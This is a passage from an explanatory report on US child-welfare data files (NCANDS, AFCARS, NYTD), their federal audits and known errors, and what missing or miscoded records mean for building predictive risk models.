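Unlike AFCARS, the Child File includes families who kept their children as well as families who lost them, and unsubstantiated reports as well as substantiated ones. A developer can use it to model substantiation, or combine it with AFCARS to model removal among children whose families an agency investigated or assessed. The Child File cannot support a model of all hotline calls, because screened-out calls appear only as totals.

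Many states do not report caregiver risk factors. According to a Child Welfare League of America (CWLA) summary of the fiscal 2023 figures, 40 states reported on drug abuse and 38 on domestic violence. In those states, 24.9 percent of victims had a caregiver with the drug-abuse risk factor, and 25.1 percent had one with the domestic-violence risk factor. About a dozen states are missing from each figure, and a blank in their data does not mean that the risk factor was absent.

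Changes in reporting can also look like changes in maltreatment. Child Trends notes that agencies screened in 23 percent fewer reports from April to September 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Pandemic lockdowns were strictest during that period in 2020, and it remains unclear how much maltreatment itself changed.

### NYTD: older foster youth

NYTD comes from the Foster Care Independence Act of 1999, which funded services to prepare foster youth for adult life and required data on whether they worked. GAO reported that the government first planned to start the database in October 2003 and then postponed it to 2005 or 2006. Data collection began in October 2010. One obstacle was that many state systems lacked the necessary fields. Of the 46 states with SACWIS projects in GAO's survey, 21 expected to need substantial changes to their systems.

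One part of NYTD has a row for each young person who received an independent-living service during a six-month period, including those who had already left foster care. The fields show the type of service, such as tutoring, job training, lessons in managing money, or help with rent.

NYTD also includes a survey. States interview a group of 17-year-olds in foster care, then try to reach all or a sample of them again at 19 and 21. They start a new group every three years. The questions cover work, education, homelessness, time in jail, health insurance, and whether the young person has an adult to turn to for advice.

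The NYTD survey is the only part of the national files in which young people describe their own lives. The main outcomes in NCANDS and AFCARS, such as a finding of neglect or an adoption, are decisions by an agency or a court. The survey can also record events that no caseworker knew about, such as a period of homelessness. This makes it a useful source of labels for models about older foster youth. However, it starts too late to help with most hotline decisions, and the young people with the least stable lives are probably the hardest to find again at 21.

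### Connecting the files

The files identify children by coded numbers instead of names. States are supposed to use the same number for a child from year to year, which lets an analyst connect Leo's rows. NYTD and the Child File both use the AFCARS number for youth in care.

These links work only within a state. If the Carters moved from Ohio to Indiana, Leo would get a new number, and an analyst would probably treat him as a different child with no history.

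NDACAN distributes the files. The Children's Bureau's 2022 maltreatment report listed the archive at Cornell University. The NCANDS Child File is free, but only eligible researchers can get it, according to the archive's mailing list, *Child-Maltreatment-Research-L (CMRL) List Serve*. The archive also revises its files, so two studies of the same year may not have used identical data. The fiscal 2024 Child File is already on its third version.

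### The newest counts and the publication delay

Child Trends counts 337,381 children in foster care at the end of fiscal 2025, the newest year available, down from 368,044 in 2022. Entries fell from 183,788 in 2022 to 167,730 in 2024, then rose slightly to 169,045 in 2025.

Other publications give different totals for the same years. ACF reported nearly 171,000 entries for fiscal 2024, about 3,000 more than Child Trends. Child Trends explains that ACF's online dashboard and the archive's AB files do not match. That mismatch may also be why the Congressional Research Service figure in the first section, roughly 175,000 entries in fiscal 2025, is higher than Child Trends's.

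Late corrections can also change the numbers. The Children's Bureau (2026) based its first estimates for fiscal 2025 on data that states had submitted by February 27. According to NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, revisions occasionally change a state's figure by a few hundred (*The latest AFCARS data are just out*, 2026).

The newest maltreatment figures are for fiscal 2024. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (2026), a University of New Hampshire bulletin, estimates 532,228 substantiated cases nationally, 3 percent fewer than the year before. Child Trends reports a slightly lower figure of 530,622 victims.

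Foster-care data now come out much sooner than maltreatment data. NDACAN's *Child-Maltreatment-Research-L (CMRL) List Serve* (2026) announced the fiscal 2025 foster-care file on May 5, 2026, seven months after the year ended. In *Top 5 Things We Wanted to See in AFCARS This Year*, the National Council For Adoption criticises the release of years-old data but acknowledges "notable progress" in recent reports. The annual maltreatment report takes more than 15 months. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* list shows that every edition since the one for fiscal 2014 has come out in January or early February, with the fiscal 2024 edition appearing on January 16, 2026.

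Because of these delays, an agency cannot use the national files to score a call that has just come in, so it has to rely on its own records. Researchers who want recent cases also have to wait. Leo's removal in May 2025 was in the research archive a year later, but the investigation that led to it was not. The agency made its finding in June 2025, so the case belongs in the fiscal 2025 maltreatment data. On the usual schedule, the Children's Bureau will publish its report on those data in early 2027, when Leo will have been back with his mother for at least eight months.

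## Audits that checked the records against case files

A state's foster-care file can pass every automated federal check and still be wrong. Under the 1993 rules, the checks covered whether the file arrived on time, whether workers had entered removal and discharge dates within 60 days, and whether the data met a 90 percent standard for completeness and internal consistency. The Children's Bureau's *State Guide to an AFCARS Assessment Review* (2003) explains that these checks could not show whether a state had included the right children or translated its own codes correctly. Officials had to examine the state's software and read the case files to find that out.

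The Children's Bureau, which is part of ACF, tried this in eight states between 1996 and 2000 and began official reviews in 2001.

### How a federal review worked

A review involved about ten weeks of preparation and five days in the state's central office. It had four main steps:

1. The state sent in the code of the program that extracts AFCARS data from its case-management system. Federal staff went through it one data element at a time, looking for state codes with no federal counterpart and definitions that did not match.
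2. State staff typed invented cases into a test copy of the system and ran the extraction program. Federal staff compared the output with the answers they expected.
3. Federal staff drew a random sample of about 110 real cases, roughly 80 from foster care and 30 from adoption. The two teams compared each AFCARS entry with the paper case file and marked the mismatches.
4. The federal team rated each of the 103 data elements from 1 to 4.

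The invented cases helped to separate software errors from caseworkers' errors. If reviewers supplied the case of a child with four placements and the output showed three, either the program had an error or the state's rules for counting placements differed from the federal ones.

A rating of 1 meant the state had not implemented the element, for example because its screens had no field for it. A 2 meant a technical fault, such as a program that took the information from the wrong place. A 3 meant the software worked but caseworkers entered the data badly or not at all, and a 4 meant there were no problems. An element with both kinds of problem got a 2 until the state fixed the software, so the number of 3s understates the problems with data entry.

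States faced no fines for poor ratings, but they had to carry out an improvement plan.

The sample was too small to give a reliable error rate for a whole state. It also came from children who had first entered care before the state's new system started, because many later cases had no complete paper file. The comparison therefore mainly tested how well the state had moved old records into the new system.

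### The two reports of 2003

Two federal watchdogs examined the data at about the same time. GAO asked states about data quality and received answers from 49 states and the District of Columbia. It also visited Colorado, Iowa, New York, North Carolina and Oklahoma, and read the federal reviews of six other states.

The second report was *Adoption and Foster Care Analysis and Reporting System (AFCARS)* (2003), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ACF's parent department. All 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico answered the office's survey. Staff from the office also watched workers enter data in five states that together had half the country's foster children.

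Almost every state told GAO that poor training and inaccurate or incomplete entries affected its data. This may overstate the problem, because GAO counted every answer from "some" effect to "very great" effect. ACF complained that the presentation was too negative. GAO did not independently check the states' answers.

The six federal reviews are stronger evidence, because reviewers had looked at the software and the files. They covered Arkansas, Connecticut, New Mexico, Texas, Vermont and Wyoming, and none of these states met the requirements for every element. GAO published the ratings for a selection of elements. Some of those most useful to a modeller are shown here, with the number of states that received each rating:

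| Foster-care element | 1: not implemented | 2: technical fault | 3: data-entry problem | 4: fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's race | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the child has a diagnosed disability | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Date of latest removal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of placements | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Current type of placement | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-term plan | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Date of leaving care | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
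| Reason for leaving care | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

GAO's full selection has 14 rows for foster care, or 84 ratings across the six states. Nine of the ratings were 4s and 57 were 2s. A state could get a 2 because its program mishandled one unusual situation, so these figures don't mean that most of the entries were wrong.

The type of fault matters to a modeller. If the extraction program is wrong, the national file is wrong, but the state's own database may be correct, in which case a model trained directly on it would be unaffected. If a caseworker enters the wrong date, or the screen does not offer the right option, the error is in both the state database and the national file.

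### Removal dates replaced by the day the system started

Some errors arose when states moved old records into new systems. In one state, 65 percent of the records that federal reviewers examined had a removal date of July 28, 1997, the day the state's SACWIS went live. The children had entered care at various times between 1988 and 1997. Federal officials told GAO that the first files from a state's new system were generally poor because transferring the data took time or the new system reset some entries.

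If the reviewers followed the sampling rule in the Children's Bureau's guide, the 65 percent applies only to children who were in the records before the new system started. Children who entered care later would have had no earlier date that could be lost. The share of wrong dates in the whole database would therefore have been lower, and would have fallen each year as more children entered care.

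For the children affected, the error could be several years. A child removed in 1990 but recorded as removed in July 1997 would appear, a year later, to have spent one year in care instead of eight. If she was born in early 1988, she would also appear to have entered care at nine instead of two. Age at removal and time in care are obvious features for a model that predicts how long a child will stay in care.

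The labels would be wrong as well. Suppose that 100 children really entered care in the summer of 1997, and 40 left within a year. Another 100 had been in care for years but have the false date, and only 10 left in the same period. The database would show 200 removals and 50 departures within a year. A model trained on it would estimate a newly removed child's chance of leaving within a year at 25 percent, when the true figure is 40 percent.

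The error could also affect a model of hotline calls. If the state had kept the report that led to the 1990 removal, a developer looking for removals within two years of a report would find none for this child. The training data would label one of the most serious calls as one that did not lead to a removal.

This error is easy to spot because no state removes so many children on one day. But deleting those records excludes the children who had been in care the longest and leaves the model with too little data on long stays. It's better to recover the true dates from the old system or the paper files, as the reviewers did for their sample.

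### Guessed race and automatic answers

Officials in Iowa told GAO that some caseworkers guessed a child's race or recorded it as unknown instead of asking the family, especially when the child was of mixed race. AFCARS also required data on whether a child was Hispanic and whether the mother was married when the child was born. Oklahoma officials said caseworkers were uncomfortable asking these questions and did not understand why the federal government wanted the information.

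Federal reviewers found a related problem in five states. Many records listed a child's race as "unable to determine", an answer meant for cases such as an abandoned child whose relatives cannot be asked. GAO blamed caseworkers for choosing it wrongly. ACF disagreed, saying that the states' software often filled in this answer automatically to keep the file from failing the test for missing data. GAO replied that reviewers had told states to fix the automatic answers and to train their caseworkers better. Caseworker error and the software probably both contributed.

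Wrong entries for race make it harder to tell whether a model treats groups differently. Suppose a model flags 30 percent of Black children and 20 percent of white children, and the two groups are the same size. If caseworkers record one child in five in each group as belonging to the other, the measured rates will be 28 percent and 22 percent, and the gap will shrink from ten percentage points to six. More generally, if a share *e* of each group has the wrong entry, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*).

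This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the model's scores. If caseworkers guess more often in rushed emergency removals, the measured gap could be too large instead of too small.

Automatic answers can affect any field. The Children's Bureau's guide warns that a state's program may turn a blank into a valid answer, which hides the missing data. If the program turns blanks into "no disability", for example, a model cannot distinguish a child without a disability from one nobody has assessed. When a state removes the automatic answer, the number of blanks jumps. The data would then look worse despite being more accurate, and a model trained on records from before and after the change might treat the new blanks as a change in the children.

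### Late entries

Caseworkers in Colorado told GAO that they were 30 to 60 days behind on data entry. They focused on entering what they needed to open a case and left the rest for later. Earlier GAO research found that caseworkers reportedly spent at least half their time on documentation, so they had little time to do more. In Iowa, new caseworkers sometimes waited two or three months for data-entry training.

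In the Inspector General's survey, 73 percent of state programme managers said that caseworkers entered data late. The federal rules did little to prevent late entry, because the timeliness standard applied only to removal and discharge dates and allowed 60 days to enter each.

States can set much stricter deadlines. New York requires caseworkers to enter case documents in its CONNECTIONS system within seven days. The audit report *Foster Care Operations* found that caseworkers in Nassau County entered 29 percent of documents late. Caseloads there sometimes exceeded the state's recommended limits, and caseworkers did not make all the required contacts with families.

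Late entry matters little in research on cases several years old, because caseworkers have usually caught up by then, but it is a serious problem for a model that scores live cases. Suppose a model predicts which foster placements will break down, and one of its features is whether the child has moved in the past 60 days. In the training data, which the developer extracted long afterwards, this is true of 20 percent of children. If caseworkers enter every move 45 days late, the database on the day the model runs contains only the moves that happened between 45 and 60 days ago, about a quarter of the total. The feature will be true of about 5 percent of children, and the model will give scores that are too low to the 15 percent who moved most recently.

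The usual test on past cases would not reveal this, because the test cases have complete records too. The developer needs to reconstruct what the database contained on the day the model would have made each prediction. That is possible only if the system stores the date of each entry and keeps old values when somebody changes them.

### One history, several counts

States also disagreed about what counted as a placement. The Inspector General gives the example of a child who goes to a foster home, returns to her parents for a trial visit, and then goes back to the same foster home. Some states would report three placements, others two because the child had lived in only two places, and others one because they did not count trial visits. The federal regulation said that trial visits were not placements, but the policy manual did not rule out any of the three answers.

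GAO cites a Child Welfare League of America survey that found similar variation. Of the responding states, 29 percent counted respite care (short breaks for the usual carers) as a placement, 25 percent counted runaway episodes, and 16 percent counted trial home visits. North Carolina told its counties to count every new place where a child slept, including a hospital, and then had to convert its figures to fit the federal definition.

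These choices mattered because a federal performance measure counted the children who had no more than two placements. The child in the Inspector General's example would pass in some states and fail in others. If a developer used the same cut-off to label stays in care as unstable, a model trained on data from several states would partly learn the states' counting rules. Including each child's state as a variable would help but would not completely solve the problem, because the extra placements appear only for certain children, such as those who run away or go home for a trial visit.

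A model trained and used within one state would be less affected, as long as the rule stayed the same and every county followed it.

The date of leaving care was just as inconsistent. Some states recorded it when a trial home visit began, some a few days later, and others when their legal responsibility ended, possibly weeks after the child went home. Leo Carter, an invented child, entered care on May 12, 2025 and went home on April 10, 2026, after 333 days. If his state kept legal responsibility for another six weeks and used that end date, his recorded stay would be 375 days. In the data for a model that predicts whether children go home within a year, Leo's label would be "yes" in one state and "no" in another.

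States differed on which children they included in the file. In the Inspector General's survey, 42 percent of states included some or all of the children in their juvenile-justice systems. These children often move through progressively less restrictive settings, for example from a detention centre to a treatment facility and then to a foster home. A state that includes them will therefore seem to have less stable foster care than a state that excludes them, even if both treat their other foster children the same way.

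### Detailed codes in a few federal categories

State systems often record more detail than the federal files allow. One state recorded specific conditions such as Down syndrome, attention deficit disorder and eating disorders. Federal reviewers told it to convert them to the broader AFCARS categories, which included "mental retardation" and "emotionally disturbed". Of the 50 states in GAO's survey, 29 said that converting detailed codes to the federal ones affected their AFCARS data, and 24 said the same about their NCANDS data.

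Grouping different diagnoses into one category can hide important differences. Suppose a state puts 270 children with attention deficit disorder and 30 with eating disorders into the same category, and placements break down for 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second. The combined rate is 72 out of 300, or 24 percent. A model that has only the federal category would estimate about 24 percent for both groups, which is close for the first group and far too low for the second.

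A conversion can also create false information. One state's system listed "Aunt and Uncle" as a type of foster family, which the state had to report as "Married Couple". An aunt and uncle who are brother and sister would therefore enter the national file as a married couple.

Some federal categories did not fit a state's practice at all. Reviewers told Texas to collect data on guardianship placements, but state officials said Texas did not support such arrangements. In a national model, the lack of guardianships in Texas would reflect state policy rather than anything about the children.

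Developers can avoid most of these conversion problems by using the state's own database, but it will still contain mistakes that caseworkers made before the conversion. Oklahoma found, for example, that some caseworkers had recorded foster parents' violations of agency policy as allegations of abuse or neglect. A model trained on these records to predict abuse in foster care would partly learn to predict which foster parents violate agency policy.

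### What changed after 2003

The number of states failing the federal standards had already fallen by the time of the two reports, from 25 for the period ending in March 1998 to 13 for the period ending in March 2001, according to the Inspector General. However, these results came from the automatic checks, which a state could pass by turning blanks into answers. Federal officials told GAO that they thought the data had generally improved, but they had not tracked individual elements and could not say how quality had changed.

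An archived Children's Bureau list shows that the bureau had reviewed all 50 states and the District of Columbia by fiscal 2015, at an average of three to four a year. Wyoming's review dates from 2001 and Michigan's from 2015, so the results cannot be combined into a national error rate for any one year. All of the reviews concern the old 1993 format.

Connecticut, one of GAO's six states, had another review in 2012. The Children's Bureau's *Connecticut AFCARS Assessment Review, 2012* lists the review's documents, which include a comparison with case files and a new improvement plan. The state apparently still had faults to correct about ten years after its first review.

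A broader federal programme, the Child and Family Services Reviews, also rates each state's information system. To pass, the system must readily show the legal status, demographic details, location and long-term plan of every child in foster care. Four of the first 32 states failed in fiscal 2001 and 2002. The information system is one of seven "systemic factors" in these reviews, according to a brief by CHAMPS (2022), a foster-care policy campaign. The Children's Bureau's *New York 2016 CFSR Final Report* (2016) shows that New York met the standard for only one of the seven, the agency's responsiveness to the community. The state's information system therefore fell short more than two decades after federal money for such systems became available in 1994.

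These reviews also involve reading case files, but to examine how caseworkers handled the cases rather than to check every database entry for accuracy. In New Mexico, for example, the Children's Bureau based its latest findings partly on 65 cases reviewed between October 2024 and March 2025.

How much the data will improve depends on the type of error. Placement counts should become less of a problem because AFCARS now collects the date and type of each placement, so an analyst can leave out trial visits in every state instead of relying on each state's total. ACF also clarified its guidance on placements in July 2002. But many states struggled at first to supply the new placement histories.

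The false removal dates of 1997 no longer affect current foster children, nearly all of whom were born later. But the same kind of error could return because many states are now moving their records from SACWIS to newer systems. A developer should look for suspicious clusters of dates around each move.

Fourteen states reported no children covered by the Indian Child Welfare Act, which suggests that automatic or careless answers persisted. Late entry will probably also continue while caseworkers have too many cases, since new software does not give them more time. Oklahoma showed unfilled AFCARS fields in red and put a traffic light on caseworkers' screens to warn them of overdue tasks. The red fields may prompt caseworkers to enter something, but they cannot ensure that the answer is right. Some caseworkers elsewhere found such alerts useful, and others found them a nuisance. GAO found no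 formal evaluation of whether any of these methods worked.

### When the case file is wrong

Federal reviewers treated the paper file as the correct version. This was reasonable for a removal date, because the file should contain a dated court order, but less convincing for a caseworker's judgement about a family.

Suppose Dana Carter's partner had been violent towards her, but the investigator never asked about it. The case notes would not mention violence, and the domestic violence box in the database would be blank. A reviewer comparing the two would find that they agreed and would miss the error.

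The comparison also became harder as agencies stopped using paper. For newer cases, the SACWIS entry was the official record, so there might be no separate file to compare it with. Reviewers could still check whether a coded field matched the case notes in the same system, but the same caseworker had often written both.

An AFCARS review covered only foster care and adoption. Reviewers might have opened Leo's file, but not Maya's, since she never entered foster care. They also would not have checked the hotline worker's decision to screen out the teacher's call. A model that scores hotline calls depends heavily on records like these, which the AFCARS reviews did not test.

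## Comparisons with outside counts: which children are missing from the records

The federal reviewers checked records of children the agencies already knew about. To learn which children are missing altogether, researchers need a source that child-welfare agencies did not create, such as teachers' observations, surveys of victims, death certificates or birth records.

### The National Incidence Study

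The government has carried out four national counts of maltreated children since Congress first ordered one in 1974, the last in 2005 and 2006. *Fourth national incidence study of child abuse and neglect*, by Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, describes how that count used "sentinels", people who meet children in the course of their work. The researchers picked 122 counties to represent the country and recruited 10,791 sentinels from schools, hospitals, police departments, day care centres, shelters and similar places. For three months the sentinels filled in a form about each maltreated child they came across, whether or not they told the child-welfare agency. The agencies supplied data on the children whose reports they accepted for investigation. The researchers then removed duplicates, applied the same definitions everywhere and scaled the results up to a national figure for a full year.

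They used two definitions of maltreatment. The Harm Standard generally requires demonstrable harm to the child. The broader Endangerment Standard also counts children whom a sentinel thought were in danger or whose maltreatment an agency had substantiated.

| | Harm Standard | Endangerment Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreated children in one year | 1,256,600 | 2,905,800 |
| As a share of all children | 1 in 58 | 1 in 25 |
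| Share whose maltreatment an agency investigated | 32% | 43% |

Roughly 850,000 harmed children therefore had no investigation. Adding another month of agency data made almost no difference, so slow paperwork does not explain this.

The chance of an investigation depended heavily on who had noticed the child. Agencies investigated 53 percent of the harmed children whom police had noticed, but no more than 20 percent of those noticed at school and 12 percent of those noticed at day care. Schools noticed more than half of all harmed children, yet the children noticed there had one of the lowest rates of investigation.

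A child whose maltreatment was not investigated may still appear in a state's database, because the state kept a record of a screened-out call or the family received an alternative response. Agencies that offered alternative responses investigated 23 percent of harmed children, compared with 38 percent at agencies that did not. The 32 percent figure therefore probably underestimates the share of harmed children who had any record. But the study could not count children whose maltreatment nobody noticed. Sedlak and colleagues suspect that it missed some babies and toddlers, who spend less time around professionals than schoolchildren do.

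### Why agencies did not investigate

The main study could not distinguish children whom nobody reported from those whose reports the hotline screened out. The researchers therefore asked hotline supervisors for their screening rules and applied them to the children who had not been investigated. Of the children who met the Harm Standard, 32 percent had been investigated, and 72 percent of the other 68 percent qualified for an investigation under those rules. If somebody had reported every harmed child, agencies following their own rules would have investigated about 81 percent of them.

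Sedlak and colleagues conclude that most of the missing children were never reported. Their conclusion assumes that hotline workers followed the rules their supervisors described, and that a caller would have given the hotline as much detail as the sentinel put on the form.

A separate survey of the sentinels only partly supports the conclusion. On average, 23 percent said they would not report a case of harm that the researchers described, which is far too few to explain how many children were never investigated. People may be more willing to say on a questionnaire that they would report a case than to report a family they know. Among sentinels whose employers let them call the agency directly, 54 percent of school staff had ever reported a case, compared with 87 percent of law enforcement sentinels. One in five school sentinels worked at a school that did not allow direct calls.

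These figures are now twenty years old. APSAC (2023), a professional society for people who work on child abuse, says the field needs a fifth study, but ACF's *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS-4)* page lists archived data from only four. Nobody can say with confidence whether agencies now investigate more or fewer than a third of harmed children.

### How many children ever have an investigation

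One year of data gives a poor idea of how many children come into contact with an agency while growing up. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated that 37.4 percent of American children have an investigation before they turn 18. The estimate was 53.0 percent for Black children and 10.2 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander children. The researchers used NCANDS Child Files from 2003 to 2014, according to the science news site Medical Xpress (2016).

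No child in those files was observed from birth to 18, so Kim and colleagues used a synthetic cohort life table, a method that demographers developed to study mortality. *Cumulative Risks of Foster Care Placement by Age 18 for U.S. Children*, which applies the same method to foster care, explains that it follows a hypothetical group of children who face the current rates at every age. Let q₀ be the share of children who have a first investigation before their first birthday, q₁ the share of the remaining children who have one at age one, and so on. The chance of at least one investigation before 18 is then:

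1 − (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁) … (1 − q₁₇)

If the yearly risk were 2.6 percent at every age, the share of children affected over 18 years would be 1 − 0.974¹⁸, or about 38 percent.

The method can give misleading estimates when rates change quickly. Agencies screened in a much smaller share of reports in 2024 than in 2017, so the estimate may not hold for children born now. The method also requires knowing which investigation was a child's first. A child who moves to another state looks like a new case in the records, which pushes the estimate up.

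Other studies give similar results. Kim and Drake estimated that 32.4 percent of children in 28 states and the District of Columbia have a maltreatment report by age 12, according to *Childhood Prevalence of Involvement with the Child Protection System in Quebec*, which reviews earlier American research. *Contact with Child Protective Services is Pervasive but Unequally Distributed* (Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues, 2021) reports a median investigation rate of 34.5 percent in the 20 most populous counties.

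Kim told Medical Xpress that investigation rates were very close to the maltreatment rates people report in surveys. Survey results vary widely by type of maltreatment. *Annual Research Review* cites a worldwide synthesis of 244 studies in which 22.6 percent of people reported physical abuse, 36.3 percent emotional abuse and 12.7 percent sexual abuse, mostly over all of childhood. For the United States, *EMDR–Teens–cPTSD*, a clinical paper, cites a national survey of about 4,000 children in which 15.2 percent had experienced maltreatment by a caregiver. Surveys can find children whom no professional noticed, but people may forget what happened or prefer not to say, and babies cannot answer.

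Two totals can match even when they count different children. Suppose that 370 of 1,000 children have an investigation and 370 experience maltreatment, but only 200 are in both groups. The agency would have missed 170 maltreated children and investigated 170 who had not been maltreated.

Kim's estimate is still compatible with the low rate in the National Incidence Study, because a child who is maltreated for years has several chances to come to the agency's attention. If such children had a 32 percent chance of being investigated in each of three years, independent of the other years, 69 percent would be investigated at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because a school that doesn't report a child one year may well not report that child the next.

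### Deaths that agencies did not count

A death leaves records outside the child-welfare agency, so it is easier to check than neglect. GAO's *Child Maltreatment* (2011) compared several sources. The NCANDS estimate of children who died from maltreatment was 1,770 in fiscal 2009, while the fourth National Incidence Study estimated 2,400 for its study year. The NCANDS estimate for fiscal 2005, which is closer to that study year, was only 1,450, or about 60 percent of the incidence study's figure. The incidence study's figure comes from a sample, however, and deaths are rare enough that it could be far off.

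The undercount seems to have occurred mainly because agencies often reported only the deaths they already knew about. In GAO's survey, 24 states said their NCANDS data on deaths included nothing from outside the child-welfare agency. Only four said they used data from the state office that keeps death certificates. Alaska, Massachusetts and North Carolina reported no information on deaths for fiscal 2009.

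GAO also cites a study of three states that compared child-welfare records with death certificates, police reports to the FBI and the files of child-death review teams. These teams of doctors, police, prosecutors and caseworkers examine how children died. The child-welfare records missed 55 to 76 percent of the maltreatment deaths the researchers identified. Every other source missed some too, but any two sources together found more than 90 percent, because they tended to miss different deaths.

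Combining sources does not help to count a death if nobody recognises the maltreatment. A medical examiner in Michigan told GAO that it was hard to establish whether someone had shaken or suffocated a baby. Some coroners cannot afford an autopsy for every child. Review teams collect much more detail than NCANDS, but they do not examine every possible case.

More recent research has better coverage, though not for every year. *Racial and ethnic differences in fatal child abuse and neglect* compares 6,182 deaths from 2003 to 2022. Seven states supplied data for the whole period, while Texas joined in 2020 and Florida in 2022. A rise in the raw count would therefore be partly due to new states joining.

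These gaps make recorded maltreatment deaths a poor label for training a model. They also limit what any model could do to prevent deaths. GAO found that agencies had confirmed an earlier incident for at least 14 percent of the children who died in fiscal 2009. Some of the others had unsubstantiated reports, but a model cannot score a child who has never come to the agency's attention.

### California's birth records

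Agency data contain nothing on children who have had no contact with the agency, according to slides posted by CWDA, California's association of county welfare directors. Birth records can supply the missing comparison group. In *Racial and ethnic disparities*, Putnam-Hornstein, Needell and colleagues (2013) searched California's child-welfare database for all 531,035 children born in the state in 2002. They matched records probabilistically, using a program that compared details of the child and parents and accepted a pair of records if enough details agreed.

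By age five, 74,182 of the children, or 14.0 percent, had a maltreatment report. The agency had substantiated maltreatment for 5.2 percent and placed 2.2 percent in foster care. USC's *Study Finds 1 in 7 California Children Suspected for Neglect or Abuse* describes a very similar result for children born in 2006 and 2007.

The researchers could not match 16 percent of the child-welfare records to a birth record. Some of those children were born in another state, but the matching program certainly missed some who were born in California. If all the unmatched children were born in California, the share of children with a report would be about 16.6 percent instead of 14.0. The study also could not follow children who left the state, so a child who moved to Nevada at two and had a report there at three would count as having none.

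*Predictors of child protective service contact between birth and age five* (Fahs-Beck Fund, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same births, found that 11 of 12 items of information available at birth were significant predictors of a later report. Almost half of the children whose mothers had received no prenatal care were reported by age five, compared with 12 percent of those whose mothers began care in the first three months of pregnancy. This shows that birth records can predict who gets reported, but not that they predict maltreatment equally well, since a hospital may report a mother partly because she had no prenatal care.

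Putnam Hornstein (2010), in *Do “Accidents” Happen?*, added death records to a similar data set of 4.3 million children, about 2,000 of whom died from injuries before age five. Injury deaths are a useful check on the records because they do not depend on an agency's finding. Youth Today's *Maltreatment allegations substantiated or not a risk factor* (2011) quotes her as saying it was reassuring that allegations "are not entirely random events". The records therefore contain some information about danger, even when the agency did not substantiate the report.

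### How a known child disappears from the data

A child can also drop out of the data after someone has called the hotline, most commonly because the agency screens out the call. *Medical Professional Reports and Child Welfare System Infant Investigations* estimates that NCANDS omits at least 2 million cases a year for this reason. State systems may keep records of these calls, but a developer has to find out for how long.

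States also expunge (delete or seal) records. Federal law requires states to have procedures for promptly expunging unsubstantiated reports from records that are open to the public or that employers use for background checks. Agencies may keep these reports in their own casework files under federal law, but some states require agencies to remove them from those files too. The national files do not show how many records states have expunged.

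Expungement can distort training data because it removes mainly unsubstantiated reports, which are less likely to end in removal. Suppose a state receives 100 reports and substantiates 16, and 8 of those 16 lead to a child's removal into foster care. None of the other 84 do, so the removal rate is 8 percent. If the state deletes the 84 unsubstantiated reports after five years, the rate among the remaining old records is 50 percent. A developer who combined old and new records would see the removal rate appear to fall from 50 percent to 8 percent, even though it had not changed.

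When families move to another state, their records do not follow them, and this affects some groups more than others. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues note that many Mexican immigrants cross the border seasonally for work, so their children may spend less time in California and have fewer chances to appear in its records.

The last way is an informal placement with relatives, sometimes called hidden foster care or kinship diversion. A caseworker persuades the parents to send the child to a relative, perhaps by saying that the agency will otherwise go to court. The agency does not take custody, so it has no removal to report to AFCARS. Child Trends surveyed agencies in 2022 about their policies on these arrangements but did not count the children. The scale of the practice remains poorly known.

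Suppose that, instead of removing the invented Leo Carter, the investigator had persuaded Dana to let him live with his grandmother for the same 333 days. Leo would still have spent almost a year away from home, but with no formal removal on record, his label in a model of removals would be "no". If caseworkers often do this when a grandmother lives nearby, the model would predict lower risk for children with relatives nearby because they are less likely to enter formal foster care, even though they are in no less danger.

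### Families with unusually long records

Some poor families have more records than their problems alone would explain, partly because case-management systems exchange data with welfare and Medicaid systems. A mother who uses a public clinic, a homeless shelter and a drug-treatment programme also meets many people who must report suspected maltreatment.

If each meeting with a professional has a 2 percent chance of leading to a report, a family with 5 meetings a year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one report (1 − 0.98⁵), and a family with 20 meetings has about a 33 percent chance. The first report can also make a second more likely if the caseworker who visits the home becomes one more person watching the family.

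In California, 21.2 percent of children with public health insurance at birth had a report by age five. The published totals imply a rate of just under 9 percent for the rest. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from closer observation and how much from greater need.

### The dispute over who gets reported

Sheely, Edwards and Fong describe mandatory reporting as a form of state surveillance that falls unequally on families, depending on their contact with hospitals, schools and police. The National Incidence Study offers some support for this view, since agencies were more than twice as likely to investigate a harmed child whom police had noticed as one whom a school had noticed. Edwards and colleagues also found that the share of Black children who have an investigation ranged from 32.9 to 62.8 percent among the 20 largest counties. Differences in poverty could explain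 some of that range, but local reporting habits and agency policies probably matter too.

Researchers who emphasise need also cite the National Incidence Study. It found that children in poor households were maltreated at more than five times the rate of other children. Sedlak and colleagues argue that poor children's greater visibility cannot plausibly explain this gap, because schools identified most of the maltreated children and teachers see children of all incomes. The first three rounds of the study found no racial differences in maltreatment, which suggested that biased reporting explained the high number of Black children in agency records. The fourth found higher rates for Black children in nearly every category. Its estimates were more precise, and critics had already argued that the earlier samples were too small to detect a difference.

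However, the sentinels were the same kinds of people who call hotlines. If teachers are quicker to see neglect in a poor or Black family, that bias may affect their research forms as well as their calls to the agency. The study can correct for maltreatment that professionals notice but don't report, but not for bias in what they judge to be maltreatment.

The California births provide the strongest evidence on race for the need side. Black children were more than twice as likely as white children to have a report by age five, but the gap almost disappeared among children with public insurance:

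| Share with a report by age five | Black children | White children | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All births | 30.0% | 13.4% | 2.2 |
| Public insurance | 41.0% | 38.3% | 1.1 |
| All others (calculated from the published totals) | about 20% | about 7.5% | 2.6 |

After Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the mother's age and education, publicly insured Black children were 5 percent less likely than similar white children to have a report and 19 percent less likely to enter foster care. They conclude that real differences in risk contribute substantially to the racial gap, but warn that their results do not show that Black and white children are treated equally.

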